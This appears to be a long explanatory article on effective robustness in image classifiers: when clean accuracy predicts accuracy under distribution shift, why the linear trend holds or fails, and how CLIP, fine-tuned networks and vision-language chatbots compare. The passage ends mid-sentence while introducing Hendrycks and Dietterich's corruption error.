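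The wildlife result is much weaker than the headline figure of 0.881, which covers only the pretrained models. Some of the scatter is probably measurement error, because the score, macro F1, gives every species equal weight and many species appear in ten or fewer test photographs.

A high R² also doesn't guarantee a precise prediction. The CIFAR-10 models range so widely, from simple classifiers on raw pixels to modern networks, that a line can account for 99% of the variation and still poorly predict the gap between two good models. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as ImageNetV2 and the satellite images, the line predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point for models with ordinary training on the original data only. If they are right, a ρ of half a point on those tests is no evidence of unusual robustness.

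The most useful finding for the confounding argument is that changes to a model's size or training alter its accuracy but leave it on the same line. Miller and colleagues varied network size and training settings, tested networks after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained others on as few as 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The models stayed on the CIFAR-10.2 line, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. The satellite images gave a similar result. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a photograph by finding the most similar ones in the training set, lies on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern networks. A new method that only has the same effect as longer training or a bigger network will therefore raise shifted accuracy on these tests by a predictable amount.

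### Where the line disappears

Clean accuracy most clearly fails to predict shifted accuracy on Camelyon17, the WILDS task in which a tumour detector must work on tissue from a new hospital. The R² was 0.40, and among models with 95% clean accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Random variation between training runs does not explain the spread. Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the scores, and the R² was still 0.39. With pretraining on ImageNet, the R² was lower, at 0.05. Randomly changing the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining between hospitals raised the R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over ten runs. However, all of these models had high clean accuracy, so nobody knows whether less accurate ones would fall on the same line.

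The test set may be part of the problem. Its 85,054 small tissue patches come from only ten slides, all from one hospital, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of patches suggests. To imitate this, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR test sets of 10,000 images by making many altered copies of a few originals. With one or two originals per class, the linear fit was very poor, but it improved greatly as they added originals. Correlated training images weakened the fit much less.

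The trend also depends on how researchers measure clean accuracy. In an early version of the wildlife dataset, the clean test set included photographs from the same bursts as the training photographs. Pretrained models had almost the same high clean scores but very different scores on new cameras, so the points formed a nearly vertical line. A later version separated the clean test photographs from the training photographs by date, and the trend became much clearer.

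Some synthetic shifts also weaken the linear trend between clean and shifted accuracy. The trend holds under fog, but adding independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 photographs reduces the R² to 0.44. The dataset also matters, since many corruptions produce a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### A simple model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple classification problem. Each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Examples of one class scatter around a point μ and examples of the other around −μ, both following a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by its weight from a list θ, adds the results, and chooses the class by the sign of the total.

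For an example of the first class, the total has a mean of θ·μ and a standard deviation of ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of weights as a vector. The classifier is right when the total is positive, so its clean accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right).$$

The other class gives the same result by symmetry. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so the probit of clean accuracy is the fraction inside the brackets.

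Now suppose a shift changes the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation from σ to γσ. Here α shrinks or stretches the distance between the classes, and Δ is a random direction in which the centre moves. Putting the new values into the formula gives

$$\operatorname{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\operatorname{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

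The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the random direction Δ. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term is typically close to zero, on the order of 1/√d.

Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.03. These values give a slope of 0.7. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy should score about 81.5% under the shift, and one with 80% should score about 72.2%. The leftover term typically changes the more accurate classifier's score under the shift by a little over one percentage point. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

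The result requires the direction of the shift, Δ, to be independent of the classifier. An attacker who has seen the weights can choose Δ to oppose them, so adversarial examples do not follow the line. Training on data from other sources may also break this independence by giving the model information about Δ.

The linear trend can also fail when a shift adds equal noise to features with unequal variances. Miller and colleagues simulated data with 500 features, of which 490 had a variance of 0.5 and ten had a variance of 0.005. They added noise with a variance of 0.125 to every feature, which multiplied the variance of the ten low-variance features by 26 and that of the others by 1.25. Large weights on the low-variance features help a classifier on clean data but make it more sensitive to the noise, so two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can have very different accuracy under the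 shift.

Real images vary unevenly too, which suggested an explanation for the poor linear fit under independent pixel noise. To test it, Miller and colleagues replaced that noise with noise of similar size that had the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence for that part of the theory, because changing the pattern of the noise restored the linear fit. The result also matters for input faults, since independent noise is a common way to simulate a faulty sensor.

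### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the linear trend starting from the observation that classifiers tend to get the same photographs right. Their explanation does not assume a normal distribution.

Suppose three models have clean accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each better model gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The test photographs then fall into bands: all three models get 60% of them right, only the two better models get the next 10%, only the best model gets another 10%, and none gets the rest. A shift changes the sizes of these bands. If each 10% band grows to 12% while the easy band shrinks to 45%, the models score 45%, 57% and 69%, and a plot of shifted accuracy against clean accuracy is still a straight line. If the first 10% band grows to 40% and the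 second vanishes, the models might score 50%, 90% and 90%, which do not fall on a straight line.

The accuracies therefore fall roughly on a line if weaker models are rarely right where stronger ones are wrong and the shift does not change the bands by very different factors. Mania and Sra give an example in which the shift is modest but three models make their mistakes independently. Their accuracies go from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points below the line through the other two. If weaker models had never been right where stronger ones were wrong, a shift of the same size could have moved the middle model at most 5.5 points from that line.

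Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of photographs, and in 76% of pairs this happened on less than 5%. For every set of three models, they also measured how often each mixed pattern of right and wrong answers occurred. Each pattern was between 0.69 and 1.38 times as frequent on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, give or take less than a percentage point. Similar mistakes and a moderate shift are therefore a plausible explanation for the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

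The explanation is less complete on CIFAR-10.1, an earlier remake of the CIFAR-10 test set. Some patterns are more than twice as common there as in the original, and the mathematical guarantee is poor, yet Miller and colleagues measured an R² of 0.995. The conditions are sufficient for a line but apparently not necessary. Checking them also requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution, which are already enough to plot the accuracies directly.

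The probit scale may not be special either. On ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra found that two straight pieces fitted to raw accuracies (R² = 0.997) did almost as well as one line fitted to probits (R² = 0.998). *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives an even simpler account, in which a test set is a mixture of easy and hard images and the shift changes their proportions. This account predicts a straight line only on raw accuracies. Several different mechanisms can evidently produce a nearly straight trend, so finding one is weak evidence about its cause.

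### When the trend curves or falls

Many of the exceptions involve spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on images in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. Using the background raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy on images of cows on beaches.

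Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied what happens when the mix of familiar and unusual cases changes. They trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which a majority group made up about 90% of the examples and a minority group made up the rest. In one dataset, for instance, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. The shifted test sets were split evenly between the two groups.

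Clean accuracy can mislead here, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gets 80% of the majority and 60% of the minority right, which gives it a clean accuracy of 78% and a shifted accuracy of 70%. Another model that relies more on the background might get 90% and 50% right. Its clean accuracy is higher, at 86%, but its shifted accuracy is still 70%.

Liang and colleagues plotted majority accuracy against minority accuracy and found that the models formed a tight curve, which they call a "moon shape". Along part of the curve, higher majority accuracy went with lower minority accuracy. The probit scale straightened the curve on datasets without a spurious feature, but not on datasets with one. A controlled experiment supports the view that the spurious link causes the curvature. The curve bent more as Liang and colleagues strengthened the link while keeping the number of images, class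 sizes and group sizes fixed.

A curve is not fatal to effective robustness, as long as researchers fit a curved baseline trend to it instead of a straight line.

A falling trend is more awkward, and Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported one on the tumour images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. Among models that came from the same network, those with slightly higher clean accuracy usually had lower accuracy on images from the new hospital.

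The models differed little in clean accuracy, so Teney and colleagues also used a training method that pushes 24 copies of the last layer to rely on different features. This produced a much wider range of models. The falling trend became obvious, but so did a rising one, which suggests that as clean accuracy increases, shifted accuracy rises up to a point and then falls.

Earlier studies may have missed this trade-off because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of training and put all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical line and the falling trends were no longer visible. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern in an earlier large study, and found no trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift. Developers normally discard models with lower clean accuracy, so a collection of published models may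 leave out those that would reveal a trade-off.

Teney and colleagues found falling trends to varying degrees in four of five other datasets, this time using well-known training methods. They also prove that, for a linear regression model, using an extra spurious feature can reduce squared error on clean data but increase it under shift. They concede it is hard to estimate how common the problem is. Their clearest plot depends on a method designed to produce unusual models, so it is better evidence that falling trends can happen than that developers will often see them.

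Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend, so that accuracy under shift falls as clean accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. They corrupted training labels with a probability of one half.

| Training labels | Did the model fit every training label? | Clean and shifted accuracy |
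|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Rise together |
| Partly wrong | Yes | Move in opposite directions |
| Partly wrong | No, for example because training stopped early | Rise together, less closely |

The reason is that a model cannot use genuine features to fit a wrong label. To fit a photograph of an airport labelled "farm", it has to use irrelevant details that happen to distinguish that photograph from the others. The weights it puts on these details may do little harm on clean data, but a shift that changes many of them at once can add up to a wrong prediction. Suppose a linear model gets an example right by a margin of 2, and a shift moves each irrelevant feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction. If there are 20 such features, each with a weight of 0.1, the margin falls by 1 and the prediction is still right. If there are 100, the margin falls by 5 and the prediction is wrong. Sanyal and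 colleagues prove a more general version, in which the shift moves the features by random amounts that on average oppose the weights.

More training data can raise clean accuracy while lowering accuracy under shift. This happened in a simulation with wrong labels, because larger training sets gave the model more wrong labels to memorise. However, corrupting half the labels is extreme, and the effect occurred on the satellite images only when wrong labels, memorisation and a spurious feature were present together.

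### Could a tight line mean a weak test?

If models often use spurious features, and a shifted test set makes those features misleading, then some gains in clean accuracy should reduce shifted accuracy. A tight rising line between clean and shifted accuracy means this rarely happened on that test. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks do not include the harmful changes in spurious features that they are supposed to test for. An earlier paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that in a suitable test, the link between spurious features and labels must reverse or become much weaker under the shift. Benchmarks that reverse this link do not show a strong rising line.

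This criticism affects how to read the results of Taori et al. Stopping a classifier from relying on backgrounds will do little for its accuracy on a test where backgrounds remain as helpful as before. The method's ρ will be near zero there, even if it would help a great deal on another shift. But a test that is poor at exposing spurious features can still be a good guide to practice. The satellite images differ in ways that really occur between years and regions, so the line is useful to someone who will face similar changes.

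Even when the overall line is tight, the trend can also fail for some examples within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that searches a shifted test set for groups of examples on which the usual trend breaks down, and they found such groups in several widely used benchmarks. Such a search will often find some exceptions by chance, so it matters that the examples in the reported groups share a recognisable theme. Where such a group exists, a model on the overall line could still do unusually badly on that kind of example.

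The apparent linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift is sometimes an artifact. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether American workers earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on workers from other places. Some models used the original table of data, while others used numerical summaries that a language model produced from each row written out as text. Many models in the second group gave the same answer for everyone.

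A model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy equal to the share of people for whom that answer is right. If 60% of workers in one state and 80% in another earn less than the threshold, every model that always predicts "less" scores 60% in the first state and 80% in the second. A cluster of these collapsed models, some distance from the others, can produce a high R² on its own, because a straight line always fits two separate clusters fairly well. Mattioli and colleagues found that collapsed models did inflate the apparent trend, but they chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so their study does not establish how often it occurs. Checking the models' predictions before fitting the line is an easy remedy.

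### Which shifts give a line?

Clean accuracy and accuracy under shift most reliably follow a tight linear trend when researchers collect a new test set by nearly the same procedure, as with ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2. Tight trends also appear for photographs of the same classes from a different source, satellite images from later years, and some synthetic changes such as fog. The trend is loose or absent for tissue images from a new hospital and for independent pixel noise on CIFAR-10. It can curve or slope downward when a spurious feature stops being helpful, and attacks on particular models can eliminate it.

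Teney and colleagues suggest that the size of the shift explains much of this pattern. Under small shifts, models with higher clean accuracy also tend to have higher shifted accuracy, while under larger shifts the trend disappears or reverses. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of pixel noise were of similar size and only one removed the linear trend. A better guide is whether the shift affects something that models of equal clean accuracy use to different degrees. For example, some tumour detectors evidently depend on staining much more than others, and clean accuracy does not distinguish them.

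Recent work extends the pattern to language models but not to every measure of reliability. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the effect of familiar-data performance before comparing language models' scores across shifts, because models that do better on familiar data were expected to do better on unfamiliar data too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines how well models recognise that an image is unlike the training data. This ability improved with clean accuracy up to about 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, and then declined very slightly.

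Researchers therefore cannot assume that a baseline trend from one shift holds for another. They need to plot ordinary models for each new shift, including some with mediocre clean accuracy, and see how far those models scatter around the trend. On Camelyon17, where models with the same clean accuracy can differ by 45 points under shift, a ρ of 5 points would be almost no evidence that a model is more robust.

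## Does "explained by higher accuracy" mean "no more robust"?

Suppose a new classifier beats an old one on shifted images, and both lie on the baseline trend. Taori and colleagues would attribute the difference to higher clean accuracy and would not call the new model more robust. The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Among ordinary models, clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy.
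2. The new model's shifted accuracy is what its clean accuracy predicts.
3. Therefore the new model's advantage is not a gain in robustness.

Clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy closely on ImageNetV2, but hardly at all on the tumour images in Camelyon17. Whether a model lies on the trend depends on which test set is used to measure its clean accuracy. Even if both premises hold, concluding that a model is no more robust requires a further assumption about why the two accuracies rise together, and a definition of "robust".

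### Confounder or mediator?

Imagine that a team publishes a new training procedure along with a large gain under shift. Perhaps the team also switched to a larger network, which did all the work. Or perhaps the network stayed the same and the procedure made the model better at recognising objects in general. With arrows running from causes to effects, the two cases look like this:

- Confounder: new procedure ← the team's choices → larger network → better recognition → higher accuracy on both test sets.
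- Mediator: new procedure → better recognition → higher accuracy on both test sets.

The procedure caused the whole gain when the network was unchanged. When the network was larger, the procedure did not affect accuracy, so it would be a mistake to credit it with the gain. We can't tell the two cases apart from a model's position on the trend, because the finished models could have identical scores. We can tell them apart with an experiment that changes only the procedure.

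Clean accuracy measures a model's general ability to recognise objects. It is not a cause in either chain, since a score on one set of photographs cannot change the score on another. Comparing models with the same clean accuracy is therefore a way to compare models with the same ability, but it works only as well as clean accuracy measures that ability.

### What the adjustment removes

A model's shifted accuracy is, by definition, the value on the trend plus its effective robustness ρ. The gain from an intervention, τ, therefore splits into two parts:

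$$\tau(f') = \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big] + \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain we would expect from the rise in clean accuracy, and the second is what the intervention adds beyond that. If clean accuracy is a good stand-in for the mediator, these are the intervention's indirect and direct effects, respectively.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, publish a fitted trend for ImageNetV2 that makes the split easy to calculate:

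$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = 0.9225\,\operatorname{logit}(x) - 0.4896$$

On this trend, a model with 76% clean accuracy should score 64.0% on ImageNetV2, and one with 80% should score 68.8%. Suppose an intervention raises a model's clean accuracy from 76% to 80% and its ImageNetV2 accuracy from 64.0% to 70.0%. Then τ is 6.0 points, of which 4.8 are expected from the higher clean accuracy and 1.2 are effective robustness, ρ. If the new model had scored only 68.8% on ImageNetV2, ρ would be zero, but the model would still label 48 more of every 1,000 shifted photographs correctly than the original did. Effective robustness excludes this gain because it compares models at the same clean accuracy.

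The reply is that a claim of lower sensitivity is a claim about the direct effect. Someone who says that a procedure makes a classifier less sensitive to changes of camera or lighting is claiming more than that it makes the classifier better. If longer training or a bigger network would have produced the same 68.8%, the result is not evidence of lower sensitivity.

This reply succeeds, but it shows only that a model on the trend is no less sensitive to the shift than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. That is a narrower conclusion than "no more robust", because the model may well be more reliable under the shift than the one it replaced. In this example it even loses slightly fewer points, 11.2 instead of 12.0.

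### Raising clean accuracy without the usual benefit

The first bracket rests on the assumption that an intervention which raises clean accuracy brings the usual rise under shift. OpenAI's image classifier CLIP put that assumption to the test in 2021, and it departed from the trend further than any model seen before. CLIP was trained to match 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a phrase for each possible class, such as "a photo of a banana". It can therefore do ImageNet's task "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

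*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet models on seven natural shifts. The best zero-shot CLIP model matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, at about 76%, but was far more accurate on the shifted images. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. Even on ImageNetV2, where almost nothing had moved models off the line, CLIP lost about 6 points, while most models lost about 12.

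Part of CLIP's advantage came from the labels. The YouTube frames have a class for people, which ImageNet does not, so an ImageNet model's prediction counts as correct if it is "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can be given the class name "person". Giving it each test set's own class names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few test sets.

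Radford and colleagues then adapted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping its learned image features and fitting a simple classifier on top, using ImageNet's training labels. Clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on a set of sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

Clean accuracy can evidently rise through knowledge that helps on ImageNet but is of little use elsewhere. Radford and colleagues did not know whether the adapted model was exploiting spurious correlations, but their result still limits the mediator argument. An intervention should raise both scores if it improves recognition in general, but not necessarily if it only fits the clean test set more closely.

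Adaptation almost eliminated CLIP's effective robustness, mainly because higher clean accuracy raised the accuracy that the trend predicted under shift. But a version adapted with 16 labelled examples per class did worse under shift than zero-shot CLIP, despite having the same ImageNet accuracy.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so the comparison did not reveal which difference mattered. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the captions used in training as a first intuitive explanation for CLIP's robustness, since they might teach a model what objects mean, not just how they look. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) tested this explanation and four others: the training set's size, its contents, the wording used at test time, and the training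 objective.

To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained one model on these images with the text and another on the same images with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained language component raised accuracy but not ρ.

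A second experiment kept CLIP-style data, about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from a collection called YFCC, but removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone. They then trained it to classify images using the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

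Models trained on ImageNet images with objectives like CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness. To rule out training-set size, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that training on random subsets of a dataset changes accuracy but not ρ. They concluded that the contents of the training data accounted for almost all of CLIP's advantage. The evidence against language and the training objective as causes is strong, because those experiments kept the images the same. It is less clear which property of the data matters. Fang and colleagues credit diversity, but YFCC and ImageNet differ in many other ways.

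Some of the more than 100 combinations of phrases and class names tested with CLIP raised its effective robustness (ρ), but only by making it much less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. The ordinary model with 76% clean accuracy scores 64.0% on ImageNetV2. Replacing half of its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes lowers these scores to about 38% and 32%. The trend predicts only 28% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 38% clean accuracy, so the altered model's ρ is nearly +4 points.

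### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Developers often train a network on one large dataset and then fine-tune it by continuing its training on the task they care about. Andreassen and colleagues measured both accuracies after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They mainly studied Big Transfer models, some of which Google had first trained on its private collection of 300 million images.

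As these models learned ImageNet, their ρ on ImageNetV2 rose, peaked and then vanished. Models that started from random weights never had a significant ρ. Both clean and shifted accuracy increased while the pretrained models lost their ρ, so they were still improving under shift. In an invented example on the same trend, a model might go from 70% clean and 62% shifted accuracy to 80% and 68.8%. Its shifted accuracy would rise by 6.8 points while its ρ fell from 4.8 points to zero. Someone who stopped training at the peak of ρ would therefore deploy a less accurate model.

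The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10.1 for networks pretrained on ImageNet. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, some effective robustness remained at the end of fine-tuning. A finished model on the ImageNetV2 trend may therefore have been well above it earlier, and may still be above the trend for another shift.

A fine-tuned model at its peak had learned something that ordinary models had not. Every ordinary model in the comparison mislabeled the same 4.8% of the test images, but the best fine-tuned model at its peak got a tenth of those right (237 images from 198 classes). Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and found no pattern. Mania and Sra had attributed the linear trend to classifiers making similar mistakes, which these fine-tuned models do not do. But making different mistakes is not enough to produce a high ρ, because CLIP adapted to ImageNet also makes unusual mistakes and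 has almost no ρ.

Forgetting how to classify the original images was not the main cause of the disappearance, at least in one experiment by Andreassen and colleagues. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved no extra effective robustness. None of the other remedies they tried combined a high ρ with high final accuracy.

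### Which clean test set?

A model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary data, but what counts as ordinary depends on the data the model was trained on. ImageNet's test photographs are much more similar to the training data of an ImageNet model than to that of a model trained on YFCC.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of clean test set can reverse which models appear more robust. The paper compared 36 ImageNet models with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust over most of the range when clean accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was measured on a test set drawn from YFCC.

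An invented pair of models shows why:

| | ImageNet | YFCC | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Trained on YFCC | 33% | 38% | 30% |

The YFCC model and the ImageNet model both score 30% under the shift. The YFCC model looks more robust when clean accuracy is measured on ImageNet, because it scores lower there than the ImageNet model does. When clean accuracy is measured on YFCC, the ImageNet model scores lower and so looks more robust.

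Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies, x and y:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y) = w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + b$$

The weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the constant b come from a least-squares fit, which replaces the line with a plane. Effective robustness is then a model's height above the plane:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_A(f), \mathrm{acc}_B(f))$$

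Here A and B are test sets that match the two kinds of training data. Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets to get a wide spread of scores. They made the test sets for YFCC and LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web, by matching captions with class names, because neither dataset has class labels.

| Models | Average ρ with ImageNet accuracy alone | Average ρ with both clean accuracies |
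|---|---|---|
| 13 trained on YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| 36 trained on ImageNet, same comparison | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| 14 trained on LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| 37 trained on ImageNet, same comparison | −5.05 | −0.02 |

These are averages over four shifted test sets, in percentage points. The fit improved most for LAION and ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings and other renditions. For that pair, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in accuracy, and the two clean accuracies together explained 98%. Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers.

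The averages near zero are weaker evidence than they look, because the plane was fitted to the same models it is used to evaluate. Taori and colleagues instead fitted their line to standard models and then compared other models against it. A better test of the plane uses models that were not part of the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average ρ fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, so the plane does predict new models much better, although ρ on ImageNet-R was 7.5 points. For models whose weights were a blend of a CLIP model and its fine-tuned version, average ρ was still 4.7 points. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about these blends because their training distribution is unclear.

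A deeper objection is that adjusting for the second clean accuracy may remove the effect under study. If broad training data make a model more robust, accuracy on a sample of those data is close to being the mediator of that effect. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), by Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, defends using ImageNet accuracy as the single baseline when comparing sources of training data. With that accuracy held fixed, ρ is useful for the comparison because it removes the effects of dataset size and training settings.

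Compared with the line, models trained on LAION do better under shift than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet score. "CLIP is more robust" is a reasonable summary of that result. It is a poor summary of the comparison with the plane, where the LAION models mostly do no better than their accuracy on both kinds of familiar data would predict.

Using the plane also requires test sets that match each model's training data, which outsiders cannot build when a company keeps those data private. It also relies on both clean test sets being much closer to the training data than the shifted one is.

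### When the shift is no longer a shift

CLIP's training data came from across the web, so it could have included the test images. Radford and colleagues searched 35 test sets for duplicates of training images and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points, and the largest estimated effect was 0.6 points.

Training images can also help without being exact copies of test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed every LAION image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet training image did. For the sketch test set, this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% before the removal. The ImageNet trend predicts roughly 14% for a model with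 the same clean accuracy, so the close matches accounted for only about 5 of the original model's 36 points above the trend.

That experiment removed sketches that closely resembled the test images but left many other drawings and paintings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in such a filtered dataset, or 11 million, were still renditions. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and used it to build a training set of 57 million natural images. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

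| CLIP's training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The CLIP models trained only on natural images kept their effective robustness on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but lost much of it on renditions such as paintings and sketches. Most of CLIP's success with renditions therefore came from having trained on them. That training doesn't explain its advantage on unfamiliar photographs, but a wider variety of training photographs plausibly does.

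If a program only needs to label sketches, it doesn't matter how it learned to do so. But training on sketches is not evidence that a model will handle a kind of change absent from its training data. CLIP's training data contained almost no images resembling the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, which was worse than a simple classifier working on raw pixels.

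### Newer vision-language models

CLIP's scores are now old, and general-purpose chatbots can classify photographs too. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them by asking them to choose each photograph's class from ImageNet's full list. It also tested two specialist models, OpenCLIP H (a successor to CLIP) and Model Soups (which averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks). The last two columns below apply the ImageNetV2 trend from Andreassen and colleagues to these results.

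| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Trend predicts | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups | 90.9% | 84.2% | 83.7% | +0.5 |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 78.3% | 74.4% | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 65.4% | +6.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 62.6% | +13.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 49.9% | +4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 48.2% | 37.3% | +10.9 |

Every chatbot is above the trend, but the most accurate model under shift is the one with almost no effective robustness.

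The chatbots' ρ values probably overstate their tolerance of the shift. Ramachandran and colleagues sent several images in each request, and one model, o4-mini, became more accurate when they sent fewer. Mistakes caused by the request format lower both scores, which can raise ρ, as in the example of the half-guessing model. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, which none of the 78 standard models of 2020 did. Its training data is private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this result reflects familiarity with similar images.

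Newer models have since replaced these chatbots, and tests have moved beyond naming objects. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests vision-language models on classifying naturally difficult images, outlining the objects in them, and answering questions about them. An ImageNet trend cannot give the expected scores for the last two tasks, so measuring effective robustness there will require a new baseline for each task, fitted to ordinary models.

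## What does each way of adjusting for clean performance assume?

Fitting a baseline trend takes dozens of ordinary models, and researchers often have only a handful. They commonly use just each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under the shift, and either subtract one from the other or divide one by the other. Each calculation implicitly assumes how an equally robust model with higher clean accuracy would score under the shift. These assumptions differ enough that the two methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

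### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich used such an adjustment in 2019, before Taori and colleagues fitted their trends. For each network f and each corruption c, let $\bar{E}_c(f)$ be the network's average error rate over the five levels of severity. Dividing it by AlexNet's average for the same corruption gives the corruption error:

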